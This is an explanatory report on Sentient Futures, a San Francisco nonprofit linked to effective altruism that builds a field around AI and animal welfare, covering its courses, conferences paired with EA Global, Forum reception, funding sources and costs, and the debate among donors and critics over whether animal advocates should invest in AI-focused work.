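# Sentient Futures in the effective altruism movement: its forum presence, events, funding and critics

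## What is Sentient Futures, and how is it tied to effective altruism?

Sentient Futures is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that was called AI for Animals until 2025. It runs conferences, courses and an online community for people who study how AI will affect animals, or who worry that some AI systems might be sentient. It describes itself as a field-building organisation, meaning one that grows the people, connections and skills of a new area through events, courses and mentoring rather than carrying out interventions. People in this area use "AI×Animals" to mean work on how AI will affect animals and on making AI systems take animals' interests into account. Digital minds are AI systems or other computer-based minds that might be conscious or able to suffer.

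Sentient Futures grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Animal welfare and AI safety are among its main causes. Its main public discussion site is the EA Forum, where organisations post announcements, reports and arguments. Readers vote on these contributions, and the vote score of a post or user, called karma, is a rough sign of approval. The movement's main conference series, EA Global (EAG), holds events each year in cities such as San Francisco, London and New York. Attendees must apply, but one application covers the whole year, so anyone approved for 2026 could register for all three of that year's events.

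### Origins and programmes

Sentient Futures says it began in early 2023 as a volunteer project. Its conference series grew out of a separate meeting at Princeton in October 2023, where the philosopher Peter Singer, Tse Yip Fai, Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff brought people together to discuss widening AI ethics to include animals and conscious machines. Most attendees were philosophers, and the programme was a single track of lectures and panels. Afterwards Constance Li, the founder and now executive director of Sentient Futures, learned that Singer was retiring from Princeton and that none of the organisers planned a second meeting. Li got their permission to hold one in London in June 2024.

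By Li's own account, an early concern for animals led Li to effective altruism and then to "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate the earnings. Li worked as a physician and built a telehealth company. While looking for places to donate, Li was dissatisfied with the existing animal organisations within EA and turned to building the movement, first by co-founding Hive, an online community for animal advocates. Planning for London 2024 took place in a channel of Hive's group chat on Slack. Li later said the group's new name better fit the goal of a good future for all sentient beings and avoided committing the group to one theory of how to get there.

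Luong and Li (2026), in *Apply to the fall 2026 Sentient Futures AI×Animals Course*, describe an eight-week online discussion course running from 19 October to 13 December, with two to three hours of preparation for each session. The topics include precision livestock farming (the use of cameras, sensors and software to monitor farmed animals), attempts to decode animal communication, alternative proteins, and animal advocacy in a period of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did). The last week covers projects and career planning. Earlier rounds were called a "fellowship". Li has said that the organisation had room for about 100 of about 300 applicants in autumn 2025, and expanded to take about 200 of 300 in spring 2026.

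People with a project idea can apply to the Project Incubator, which matches them with mentors for eight weeks. Li said the first round had about 40 groups. It ended with two days of online talks, and the programme for *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2*, on 7 May 2026, listed 20 early-stage projects on AI and animals. A residency in San Francisco started the same spring, and the first resident arrived on 1 April 2026. Sentient Futures offers residents housing, a desk, weekday lunches and need-based stipends for stays of two weeks to six months, and introduces them to AI companies, biotech founders and funders. It also runs a monthly newsletter and a Slack community. At the end of 2025 it reported nearly 2,000 newsletter subscribers and more than 1,100 Slack members, and by the following April Slack membership had passed 1,500. These figures count sign-ups, so they measure the network's reach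 better than its activity.

The organisation also does some work of its own, mainly building benchmarks that score AI models on how they treat animals in their answers. Li's team presents these projects as exceptions to its usual field-building.

### The conferences

The table lists the conferences that Li's group has run or announced and for which it has published dates. All attendance figures come from the organisers.

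| Conference | Dates | Reported attendance | Nearest EA Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 3 June 2024, then a two-day retreat | About 130, including 50–70 on Zoom | London, 31 May–2 June 2024 |
| Berkeley | 1–2 March 2025 | Nearly 550, of whom 250 in person | Bay Area, one week earlier |
| London | 30 May–1 June 2025 | "Almost 900", of whom about 115 in person on the main day | London, 6–8 June 2025 |
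| New York | 9–10 October 2025 | More than 90 | New York, 10–12 October 2025 |
| San Francisco | 6–8 February 2026 | 200–300 planned | San Francisco, 13–15 February 2026 |
| San Francisco | 12–14 March 2027 | Still to come | San Francisco, 19–21 March 2027 |

The London 2024 event drew 50 to 60 people to two rooms at the London School of Economics, where some sat on the floor, while another 10 to 15 watched a livestream across town. About 40 stayed for the retreat. Nine months later, the Berkeley conference had 250 people on site and about 80 sessions. Sentient Futures' *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective* credits the growth to early, personal invitations. The organisers began recruiting speakers more than six months ahead and used well-known names, including Singer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, to attract others. Volunteers did most of the work. The organisers describe an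 audience that included economists, AI researchers, investors and journalists as well as animal advocates.

In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, Sentient Futures claimed "3 conferences with 1,600+ participants" for the year. Its separate reports give nearly 550 for Berkeley, almost 900 for London and just over 90 for New York, or about 1,540 in total. Reaching 1,600 requires counting others, such as the 150 guests at a party after the New York event. Even the lower total is generous, because the London figure includes more than 750 views of a YouTube livestream, some of which may be repeat views or people who left after a minute. Sentient Futures counted only roughly 115 people at the Friday conference in London and a little over 20 at an online event that weekend. In-person attendance on the main days of the three conferences was about 455, probably including some people who went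 to more than one. That is still several times the turnout of the year before.

Attendance in 2026 is harder to establish. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026* (Woodward, 2025) announced a February gathering with a planned attendance of 200 to 300 people. The Sentient Futures event page advertised guests including Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, and Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic. *The Bay Area's animal welfare movement wants to recruit AI*, published by MIT Technology Review on 23 March 2026, covered the summit and described animal advocates and AI researchers meeting at Mox, an informal coworking space. The article gives little indication of how many people came or what they did afterwards.

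Li wrote in spring 2026 that a sixth conference would directly follow the incubator's showcase in May, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Forum's page of posts about Sentient Futures, which runs to late June, has no announcement of it, though the page also omits at least one earlier announcement. The 2027 summit is officially the seventh in the series, which fits either possibility. If Princeton was the first conference and Berkeley the third, as the Berkeley report counts them, then February 2026 was the sixth and there was no conference between then and March 2027. If Princeton is excluded, as Li's remark requires, then February 2026 was the fifth and there was one conference in between.

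### Pairing with EA Global

The dates in the table are close together on purpose. After New York, Sentient Futures stated that it would "continue pairing our conferences with EA Global events going forwards". At the first attempt, in 2024, the conference opened the morning after EAG London closed, and several people came exhausted, fell ill or skipped the retreat. Li then talked about holding the next one before EAG and leaving a day or two of rest. Since then the gap has usually been a week, but the second day of the New York conference fell on the opening day of EAG, according to the dates in EA Global's *Upcoming conferences*.

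At Berkeley, the organisers ran smaller events during the week between EAG and their own conference and housed about 50 people for free, to encourage those who had flown in for EAG to stay on. Sentient Futures gave "lots of discount codes" to people who had attended EAG Bay Area. Its organisers adapted many of EAG's document templates for their own handbooks. They also paid for Swapcard, an app for arranging one-to-one meetings, which they said proved essential partly because of the "significant overlap" with EAG's audience.

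Ambitious Impact, an organisation close to EA that helps start new charities, lent its office for the weekend "unconference" at London 2025. Participants proposed and ran the sessions themselves. The online version took place in a virtual coworking space that belongs to the EA community. In New York, the party on EAG's closing night drew about 150 people, more than Sentient Futures' own conference had. Sentient Futures noted that many of them came from outside its community and called the evening a great opportunity to make itself known to EAG attendees.

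The 2027 summit follows the same policy. In an entry dated 28 July 2026 in *David Solar's Quick takes*, an EA Global organiser's running Forum thread, Solar (2025) gave the dates of EA Global San Francisco as 19–21 March. Three weeks later, in *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027*, Li and Zoe L (2026) announced their summit for the weekend before, again at Mox. The tentative guest list again includes Leike, along with a research engineer from the Center for AI Safety and a programme manager from Ambitious Impact.

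Sentient Futures took all of these steps itself. They are good evidence of where its organisers expect to find their audience, but they don't show that EA Global's organisers or the movement's funders rank the work highly.

### What attendees reported

Most public information about the value of these events comes from feedback forms. At Berkeley, 85 people replied, most of whom had attended in person. They reported an average of seven new connections, defined as people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, and thought three of the seven might speed up their work through a job lead or a collaboration. In New York, 31 people replied, about a third of those present. Twenty-six of them said they had made at least one such useful connection, and 97% rated chance conversations as valuable or extremely valuable.

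These favourable numbers come from people who chose to answer. Those who left early or got little from the day had less reason to fill in a form, and many attendees had paid to be there, which may have made their answers more positive. A larger problem is that the surveys asked people to guess about the future only days after a conference. None of the reports includes a six-month follow-up on how many of the promising contacts led to a job or a project. As anecdotal evidence, Li cited a funding conversation at the 2024 retreat that led to a $45,000 grant, and the Berkeley organisers cited a project on invertebrate welfare that began in the shared housing.

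The London 2025 replies were less flattering and therefore more informative. Around 80% of respondents said the events had changed their thinking moderately or slightly, and only 15% reported a major change, which Sentient Futures found lower than expected for such a young field. Among people who attended both parts, 25 preferred the unconference and 4 preferred the conference, which had invited speakers. The organisers concluded that the field needed "less breadth and more depth". Most of all, they wanted more people with AI expertise at the next event. That shortage is notable in a group whose subject is AI, and it may explain the guest lists of 2026 and 2027.

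### The record on the Forum

The Forum profile of Sentient Futures lists twelve posts between June 2024 and April 2026. The report on Berkeley had the most karma, with 137. The report on London 2024 and an account of a wargame about AI and animals had 81 each, and the report on London 2025 had 64. The summit announcements had 37 for 2026 and 46 for 2027. Recruitment posts had less, with 24 for the residency, 17 for the incubator, 9 for the spring 2026 course and 6 for the autumn 2026 course, though the last may have been counted soon after it was posted. A related post from July 2025 on how the first benchmark came about had 138, but it is not listed on the organisation's profile.

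The twelve posts drew little discussion. Five have no comments, and the other seven have 30 in total, including thanks from the organisers and an automatic summary by the Forum's staff.

Karma is a poor measure of support for the cause. People who run events read reports on events, and one commenter recommended the Berkeley report to operations enthusiasts. When such readers upvote a report, they are rewarding candid bookkeeping. Low scores can also mislead. The spring course announcement got 9 karma, but the course drew about 300 applicants, by Li's figures. An announcement gives readers little to agree or disagree with, and the people who want the course apply and move on. The scores support only the narrower claim that Forum readers notice Sentient Futures when it has something to report and mostly pass over its advertisements.

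The post about the wargame is the clearest example of one that gave readers something to think about. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw, just before a conference of animal advocates, to simulate how their strategies would fare if AI advanced quickly. Sentient Futures adapted the game from a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, gave early guidance. Each player took a role close to their own expertise: a government, an AI company, a meat producer, an alternative-protein firm, a funder, an advocacy group or the press. They had three hours to play four rounds.

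The story opened in January 2029 with China exporting an AI-run system for caged chickens to parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Animal welfare did badly from there. The United States had already banned cultivated meat, and campaigns in Africa failed because chicken was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming and won briefly, until AGI made them replaceable. Sympathetic staff at the AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. By the last round, however, the United States and China were close to war, and governments cared far more about food supply than animal welfare.

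The organisers advised advocates to build ties with AI companies early, prepare for sudden large donations, and learn to argue in terms of food security. They also warned that the game was not a prediction and that its value depended on how well players understood their roles. Next time, they said, they would push players to spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race. That weakens the most striking result, which was that every run ended in a confrontation between the United States and China. The game is based on an exercise about that race, so the ending may reflect its design more than the real world. The game does show advocates who had never rehearsed such a situation how unready they were, and one participant made the same point about the players in the animal groups' roles.

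It is unclear how much this Forum activity matters to Sentient Futures. In a Forum exchange in spring 2026, Li wrote that the main plan was to give people who are already convinced the contacts, knowledge and resources to start their own projects, rather than to persuade the public, other effective altruists or animal advocates. Most of the discussion happens in the Slack, which Li said is deliberately hard to join. Its members had sent 9,388 messages over the previous month, of which 64% were direct messages, 32% were in private channels and 4% were in public ones. Li explained that the programmes already had more applicants than they could take, and that time spent explaining the field to newcomers would be better spent on running a good conference.

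On that account, a thin Forum record is to be expected and cannot count for much against the organisation. Outsiders also have very little to go on, since even someone inside the Slack would see only the one message in 25 that is posted in its open channels. But Li's description does not quite fit the events. Sentient Futures gave discount codes to EAG attendees and celebrated a party for drawing newcomers from EAG, which an organisation with no interest in winning over effective altruists would be unlikely to do. More likely, it uses effective altruism to recruit the minority who are already inclined to care about animals and digital minds, and does not spend much effort on the rest.

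## Who pays for Sentient Futures, and how much does it spend?

Sentient Futures has disclosed much more about the cost of its conferences than about the rest of its spending. The four conferences from London 2024 to New York 2025 cost about $136,000 in total. The money appears to have come from ticket buyers, individual donors, a few small grants and Li personally. The organisation's reports, appeals and funding requests include no annual budget and list none of effective altruism's large funders as a donor.

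### What the conferences cost

After New York, Sentient Futures published a cost per attendee for each of its three 2025 events.

| Conference | Total cost | Ticket income | Reported cost per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024 | About $6,000 | Not published | Not published |
| Berkeley, 2025 | About $74,000 | About $23,000 | $296 |
| London, 2025 | About $36,000 | About $12,700 | About $240 |
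| New York, 2025 | $20,109 | Not published | $217 |

The last column doesn't subtract ticket income, so it overstates what donors had to cover. At Berkeley, Sentient Futures charged between $75 and $800 depending on financial need and took in about $23,000. That left $74,000 − $23,000 = $51,000, or $204 for each of the 250 people who came in person. This figure leaves out online viewers because they cost very little, whereas those on site got two lunches and some also got free housing. Dividing by all 550 or so participants would give $93.

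The London 2025 figure of $240 per attendee is more doubtful, because it implies 150 attendees and only about 115 people came to the main day. The organisers may have also counted people who came only for the weekend. Dividing by 115 gives $313, which would make London the most expensive of the three per head instead of the second cheapest. Tickets, at a standard price of £150, covered nearly £9,500 of the £27,000 that Sentient Futures spent. After subtracting ticket income, the cost was about $203 for each person at the main day, almost exactly the Berkeley figure.

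The London event also went over its budget of £23,500. The organisers spent just under £5,000 on free hostel beds for about 20 people. They thought this was worth it for the time people spent together, and regretted only that they had not paid for a better recording team. The New York event cost less because it was smaller and a day shorter, and the venue offers low prices to groups with a social purpose.

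London 2024 cost so little because other people covered most of the expense. Two venues were free, attendees bought their own meals on two of the days, and Li organised the event full-time for two months without pay. Li described all this in a funding request for the Berkeley conference, posted on Manifund, a platform where projects in and around effective altruism request funding and donors or grantmakers fund them publicly. The savings had drawbacks. Rooms were crowded, one venue confirmed only a month ahead, and Li had to drop other work.

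In the same request, Li wrote that EAGx events "typically cost $150–500k". These are regional conferences that local organisers run under the EA Global name. Berkeley's $74,000 is about half the bottom of that range. But Li made this comparison in a fundraising pitch and gave no attendance figures for the EAGx events, so it doesn't show which kind of conference costs less per person.

### Who has paid so far

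Sentient Futures first relied on Li's own money and unpaid work. Li paid for London 2024 and later recovered most of the cost from donors on Manifund. By then Li had approached four grantmakers in effective altruism, AI safety and animal welfare without much success. When a donor suggested the EA Animal Welfare Fund, Li replied that the application was time-consuming and, given that record, probably not worth the effort until the group had more staff. Li was still "self-funded" in early 2025, according to *Animal Advocacy Innovation Hub in the Bay Area*, a request on Manifund for a shared office.

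The next substantial support came from three individual donors, whom Li did not name. Together they gave $10,000 towards Berkeley and paid for a programme lead for a year. The programme lead was probably much the larger expense. In mid-2024 Li was trying to fill a $48,000 gap in the funding for a full-time post. That gap was 46% of the total, so the full cost was about $104,000. If the three donors paid close to that amount for the programme lead, they gave more than any other source on record.

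Li asked Manifund's users for $30,000 to cover the rest of the Berkeley budget. Li's Manifund account lists at least $13,584 in gifts to the conference, more than half of it from a single donation of $7,500. That donation almost certainly came from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kidd wrote on Manifund that the gift covered a quarter of the cost because a quarter of the previous conference's content was about digital minds, and $7,500 is exactly a quarter of $30,000. The donation came to only a tenth of the conference's final cost.

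Kidd's reasoning matters because Li was unsure whether to keep digital minds in the programme and had said that enough support for the topic would settle the question. Another donor gave digital minds as the reason for contributing, while several others mentioned only animals. Covering both subjects seems to have raised money that a conference on animals alone would not have.

Li later wrote that the Berkeley event went "way over the initial budget". Ticket sales, the three donors and the listed Manifund gifts account for about $47,000 of the $74,000. The remaining $27,000 or so has no named source. The funding for London 2025 is better documented. The group put in £7,500 of its own money, an unnamed benefactor gave £9,000, and ticket sales brought the total to about £26,000, roughly £1,000 less than the event cost.

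At the end of 2025, the funder Mobius offered to match up to $10,000 in donations to a public appeal by Sentient Futures. The appeal had a goal of $20,000 and shows $40,000 raised, but it is unclear whether that total includes the match. If it does, other donors gave $30,000.

### The requests of 2026

The incubator requested $12,000 to $24,000 on Manifund for computing and access to AI models. Larger options, up to $60,000, would cover three rounds. Sentient Futures planned to take 180 to 200 participants in autumn 2026, working on 75 to 100 projects. A $24,000 grant would provide at most $320 per project, and at the lowest funding level only the best projects would get any money. The pitch, aimed at AI safety donors, presented the incubator as a way to reduce existential risk from AI and listed career moves into AI safety among its measures of success.

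Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, approved the request and praised the organisation's growth. Chen has supported Li's projects for years. When offering $500 for the shared office in 2025, Chen disclosed that Li was a friend and that much of the money would go to Mox, the coworking space. Such ties are common in a field this small, but they make Manifund's enthusiasm weaker evidence of what an unconnected funder would think.

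Marcus Abramovitch, a former trader who has given away about $1.5 million, mostly to animal charities, awarded $20,000 through a new Manifund programme called the Falcon Fund. The money was for participants in the residency and others to write "mid-training" data, text that a developer feeds to a language model between its general training and the final shaping of its behaviour. The examples show AI systems treating animals well and explain the reasons, in the hope that a model will apply those reasons to new situations. On Manifund, Abramovitch argued that animal advocates would explain such reasons better than an AI company's staff could.

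Abramovitch also published doubts about the project, calling it "quite speculative" and saying it might prove useless. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for preferred behaviour, could erase whatever the data had taught it. Abramovitch's main reservation was that the work was "unlikely to have very large effects on models, at least at this scale". Abramovitch funded it anyway because the idea looked promising, Sentient Futures did not have enough money, and Abramovitch knew of no other grantmaker who would fund it. Abramovitch thought the project could use more than $20,000 but held back mainly because the fund's own income was uncertain.

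Li answered that the group had asked for support for the whole residency, and that this was one of its many projects. Abramovitch accepted that the money would partly free up other Sentient Futures funds. But the published reasoning is about training data and hardly covers whether housing and connecting people in San Francisco is a good use of money, which limits how far the award can be read as an endorsement of the residency. Li had also given $1,000 to the Falcon Fund, a small sum compared with the award.

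The residency's request on Manifund was later $4,950 short of its goal. Li's account also lists $20,000 that an unnamed donor gave to the incubator about a month after Abramovitch's award. This may be a second gift or Abramovitch's award under another heading, since the account shows no $20,000 for the residency.

### What is missing from the public record

The closest figure to an annual budget comes from Li's request for the shared office, which said in early 2025 that AI for Animals had a funding gap of $150,000 for the rest of the year. Planned spending must have been higher, since the gap covers only what nobody had yet agreed to fund, but actual spending may have been lower than planned if the money never arrived. The three conferences of 2025 cost about $130,000, and courses, staff and rent were additional expenses. By 2026, the incubator request listed a team of five, and Li had reported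 renting an office at Mox for $3,200 a month. If all five people draw salaries, wages are probably now a bigger expense than conferences, but none of the requests gives a wage figure.

Tax filings would be the best check on Sentient Futures' finances. It is a registered US charity (employer identification number 39-3072111), and such charities must file a yearly return. For all but the smallest, the return shows total income, total spending and senior staff pay. Sentient Futures does not cite a return in its fundraising material.

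Public grant lists from the two most obvious animal welfare funders do not name Sentient Futures. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) reports that the EA Animal Welfare Fund approved 21 grants worth about $2.5 million in that half-year. It lists the 11 the fund had paid, and most of the others remain unnamed. One of the 11 gave $60,000 to Open Paws, which builds AI tools for animal advocates and had organised a hackathon with Li's group, so the fund does support some work on AI and animals. In early 2026 Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses and funds animal charities, awarded $1.3 million to 25 of the 447 projects that had expressed interest. Its *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients* (2026) does not include Sentient Futures, though one grant is anonymous. Neither list shows who applied, so Sentient Futures may have been turned down or never have applied.

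Sentient Futures' accounts and requests also mention no grant from Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, The Navigation Fund or Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), though such grants may exist. Li wrote in early 2025 that AI for Animals had "various individual and institutional donors", so at least one institution was funding it by then, but Li did not say which. The funders' own disclosures are also incomplete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in its 1 November version, warns that Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest AI grants. It also describes a private Longview fund for digital minds that has no working public page.

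### The money around it

Very little money is set aside for AI×Animals work. In January 2026, The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute pooled "over US$300,000" for a joint call, announced on the EA Forum in *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* (Xia and Taylor, 2026). The funders expected to support 5 to 20 projects with $10,000 to $50,000 each, and thought there were enough good ideas to use $500,000. One of their three priorities was field-building, including events that bring animal advocates and AI experts together in places such as the Bay Area and London. This comes close to describing Sentient Futures, although the call did not mention digital minds. The announcement came before any awards, so it doesn't show whether Sentient Futures received one.

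The Falcon Fund is the other funder with a particular interest in this area. Abramovitch and Austin (2026) launched it on 24 April to make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week. In *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, they argued that AI safety funders mostly ignore animals, while animal welfare funders plan for a world that AI has barely changed. An organisation that works between the two fields can easily fail to get funding from either. The fund aimed to raise $2 million by mid-May. By late September it had made five grants totalling $140,000, and by 1 November its Manifund page showed $272,000 in contributions. A renewed call offered $500,000, which suggests that some donors gave by other routes, but the fund still appears well short of its target.

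A larger sum may come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving and mostly supports work on existential risk. In 2026 it opened its first funding round for animal welfare, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million and a particular interest in AI. Animal charities with no connection to AI are also eligible. As of November 1, the fund had not announced its choices, but it expected to do so by the end of the month.

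AI safety funders give far more than Sentient Futures spends. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and expects about $1 billion in 2026. At the 2025 rate, Coefficient gave as much every three hours as all three of that year's Sentient Futures conferences cost. The OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, may add $250 million this year. Many of these numbers are best guesses, but the gap would remain large even if they were far off.

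Animal charities have begun to receive large gifts from people who grew rich in AI. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient's work on farmed animals, put the 2026 total at roughly $40 million by the end of July, according to *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Only about $2.5 million of that can be traced to the podcast's own fundraising campaign. In an August newsletter, *The AI Windfall*, Bollard (2026) proposed spending the new money on ending cages, stunning fish before slaughter, supporting advocates in Asia, and raising salaries. He also favored projects that use AI to speed up campaigns or improve alternative proteins. The newsletter does not mention Sentient Futures, digital minds, or efforts to make AI models take animals into account.

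Neither Fore nor Bollard traces any of this money to AI×Animals field-building. Some may have reached the field through private donors, and Sentient Futures is well placed to ask for donations because it has contacts at AI companies. One per cent of Bollard's $40 million is $400,000, enough to have paid for all of the organisation's 2025 conferences three times.

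## Should animal advocates put money into AI work?

Supporters of AI×Animals work think it deserves far more than the few hundred thousand dollars funders have set aside for it. They argue that AI systems will make or shape many decisions about animals, and that the values in those systems may become fixed. They also argue that because few people work on the problem, a small change now could affect a very large number of animals. Many sceptics accept most of this but doubt that anyone knows which projects to fund. They also point out that the same money could go to campaigns with measured results.

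### The case for acting early

People farm 80 to 90 billion land animals a year, according to *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 review of the field, and AI already helps with monitoring, feeding and slaughter. Chatbots affect animals less directly, for instance when a farmer asks which insecticide to spray or a canteen manager asks for a menu. A model that tended to suggest lentils instead of chicken would spare many animals. Even suggesting beef instead of chicken would do so, because one cow yields as much meat as many chickens.

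These effects would matter more if they lasted. Value lock-in happens when certain values become so fixed in powerful institutions or AI systems that they are very hard to change later. Supporters worry about it most in connection with transformative AI. Indifference to animals could spread from one AI model to the next because a company may reuse the written principles that guided one model when it trains another, and because later models learn partly from text that today's models produce.

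*Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, from Anima International, an animal charity that campaigns mainly in Europe, compares the present to 1935. Farmers in New England were then experimenting with the first battery cages, while animal advocates were busy with carthorses, strays and vivisection. The lesson is that advocates should act before an industry comes to depend on a cruel practice. Niki Dupuis has offered a less encouraging comparison with 1800, when an advocate planning for the future could hardly have foreseen factory farming and would probably have worked on the wrong thing. Much of the dispute is about whether today is more like 1935, when the cages already existed, or 1800.

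The claim of neglect has stronger support. The 2026 review cites a survey by Owe and Baum that found little concern for animals across 77 AI ethics courses, more than 200 papers and 73 statements of principle. One researcher estimated in 2025 that at most a dozen people spent any of their full-time work on how transformative AI could harm animals, and that nearly all of them were working on building the field.

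Supporters also ask for little at first. In *AI Alignment*, Peter Singer, Tse Yip Fai and their co-authors argue that AI systems should avoid harming animals when this requires little sacrifice. A modest request is more likely to be accepted, but it would do less for animals whose suffering is profitable.

### What the same dollar could buy

The share of Polish hens in cages fell from 87% in 2014 to about 63% in 2025. Over that period Anima International pressed food companies to promise to stop using cage eggs, then checked whether they kept their promises. Its latest check covered more than 170 companies. Anima also hired two outside researchers, Nuño Sempere and Saulius Šimčikas, to evaluate its Polish programmes. It reports that each dollar improved 1,947 "suffering-adjusted days", a unit that accounts for how badly and how long an animal suffers.

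At that rate, the $20,000 that the Falcon Fund gave Sentient Futures would have bought about 39 million such days. The rate is an average over past work, so further donations may achieve less, and Anima benefits from publishing a favorable figure. But donors can at least trace how their money funds a campaign, how the campaign wins a promise from a company, and how that promise affects hens. Even a strong defender of AI×Animals spending, who surveyed the field in April 2026, found it hard to blame animal charities for holding back when a dollar can keep a hen out of a cage for ten years.

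However, the cage-free estimate also depends on a prediction about the future. The evaluation of Anima's Polish work gave a median estimate of 37 years for how long companies' promises would stay relevant. If AI radically changes the food industry before then, much of the expected benefit will disappear.

### Would today's plans survive?

Anima asked for advice on this problem, and Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West wrote a memo in response, *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025). Vaintrob works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and West at METR, which measures the abilities of AI models. They spent two to three days on the memo, had little background in animal advocacy, and asked readers to treat their conclusions as best guesses.

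They concluded that radical changes to animal advocacy were not yet warranted, although both expected little about the world of 2035 to be as it is today. They thought such a change would make most of advocates' current tools ineffective. For example, a pledge by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs might mean nothing once human labour has lost its economic value or McDonald's no longer exists. They therefore advised advocates to count mainly the benefits that arrive before the change, perhaps by ignoring everything more than ten years away. One rough adjustment of this kind cut the median life of the Polish promises from 37 years to 9. If the benefits shrank in the same proportion, each dollar would buy about 470 suffering-adjusted days instead of 1,947.

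Vaintrob and West set a harsher test for projects that aim to help animals after the change. They would give such a project almost no value unless someone could give a concrete reason why its effects would be good and would last. Some supporters reply that so many animals may be at stake that even a tiny chance of success justifies the cost. But the number of animals makes a tiny chance of doing harm matter more too, and Vaintrob and West thought harm was about as easy to cause as good.

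They applied this test to attempts to make AI systems' values kinder to animals. Developers may train future models in completely different ways, and would then stop using today's principles and test questions. Even if the values lasted, competition might override them. Farmers who care about animals struggle to run cruelty-free farms because rivals undercut them, and AI systems could face similar pressure.

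Fixing a value too early might also backfire. West mentioned the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure disrupted. If an AI system enforced that rule, it could prevent people from engineering farmed animals to feel less pain. Vaintrob and West also expected new technology to replace farmed animals much as tractors replaced oxen, so most of the animals left might be wild. A model trained to consider only the welfare of hens would be poorly prepared for that change.

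The two recommended more research, using AI in ordinary campaigns, and watching for laws that could preserve farming by accident. For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which might keep farms in business even if nobody wanted the meat. They thought people in the right position could usefully work on AI values, but they did not recommend moving money to that work from other promising projects.

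On field-building, they favoured "flexible" capacity to help animals in a world that AI has changed, but opposed building a mass movement around AI and animals. Li replied that Sentient Futures was building the capacity to test promising ideas quickly. A course with 200 students could count as either capacity-building or movement-building. Ariel Simnegar, a donor who planned to give mostly to Li's group that year, asked whether its movement-building was more promising than its benchmark, and West did not feel qualified to answer.

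Lewis Bollard questioned the steep discount. He sketched six futures for 2050, and in three of them people still ate at McDonald's and the cage-free promise still counted. West answered that a rise of about 40% in egg prices had already given companies an excuse to abandon such promises, and a complete economic upheaval would give them a better one. Another commenter thought it more likely than not that AI's radical effects would take over ten years to arrive or would never come. On that view, a ten-year cut-off discards a lot of benefit. The case for the cut-off depends on a particular forecast, so the case for demanding a concrete reason is stronger because it holds on almost any forecast.

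In March 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should choose between causes, extended the argument on the Forum. Dickens saw only two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world so strange that neither factory farming nor present-day politics survives. Vaintrob and West had allowed for a future in between, in which AI matters about as much as the internet did, and thought it might be the most promising one to plan for.

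Dickens criticised advocates who expect AI to perfect cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) but farm lobbies to keep blocking it as they do now. An AI able to do any human job would also replace the campaigners and policy experts whom those advocates plan to train. For the same reason, Dickens thought some ideas in the funders' joint call for AI×Animals projects, such as teaching charity staff to use AI, would soon be out of date.

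Dickens agreed with Vaintrob and West about research, lock-in and the danger of focusing on farmed animals, but reached a different conclusion about where to work. Vaintrob and West favoured putting most effort into work that brings benefits soon. Dickens did not object to ordinary campaigns, but wanted advocates who plan for advanced AI to address superintelligence itself, including who controls it and whether its developers can direct it at all. In the comments, Dickens said, without much confidence, that campaigning for a pause in AI development was probably the best option for animal advocates. Neither position gives much support to a large programme of AI×Animals projects on farming.

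### A request for one concrete example

The sharpest public challenge, *AI and animal welfare*, appeared a day after the Falcon Fund launched in April 2026. Its author, who signs as Siobhan, had worked for animal advocacy organisations for several years. Siobhan argued that AI systems treat animals badly because they faithfully carry out what people want, including cheap meat. In Siobhan's view, advocates could at best make these systems slightly more concerned for animals, and that concern would not last once it threatened profits. Siobhan asked supporters to specify which company is planning what, what action would change the plan, and how many animals would suffer less as a result.

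Siobhan thought cultivated meat was a better use of AI. Producers need to find the right combination of nutrients, growth factors and temperatures for their cells, and to design scaffolds that let the cells grow into something with the texture of meat. AI might find good options faster than laboratory trial and error.

Li replied that Siobhan was probably confused because Sentient Futures had failed to explain itself. Defending its choices, Li said that applied projects such as cultivated meat need capital and industry expertise that the AI×Animals field lacks, and that even experienced food scientists were losing their jobs. Li added that cultivated meat faces bans, already attracts public research money, and might not win over consumers even if it worked. Li still thought fighting the bans was one of the more important things advocates could do, but that other people were better placed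 to lead that work.

Li thought the most advanced AI models would be easier to influence. Li wrote that staff at AI companies care more about animals than most people do and had already given many millions of dollars to animal welfare. Some, in Li's view, only needed a good benchmark or a striking test failure to persuade their colleagues. Li also cited the EU's AI Code of Practice, where a small, mostly volunteer group had won a mention of nonhuman welfare with almost no opposition because the animal industries were not paying attention.

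Li's last argument was that advanced AI might one day be able to weigh the complicated trade-offs of helping wild animals, whose suffering is mostly not caused by people. Current models reason badly about the subject and default to favoring conservation and leaving nature alone, so Sentient Futures was producing training text that showed AI helping animals.

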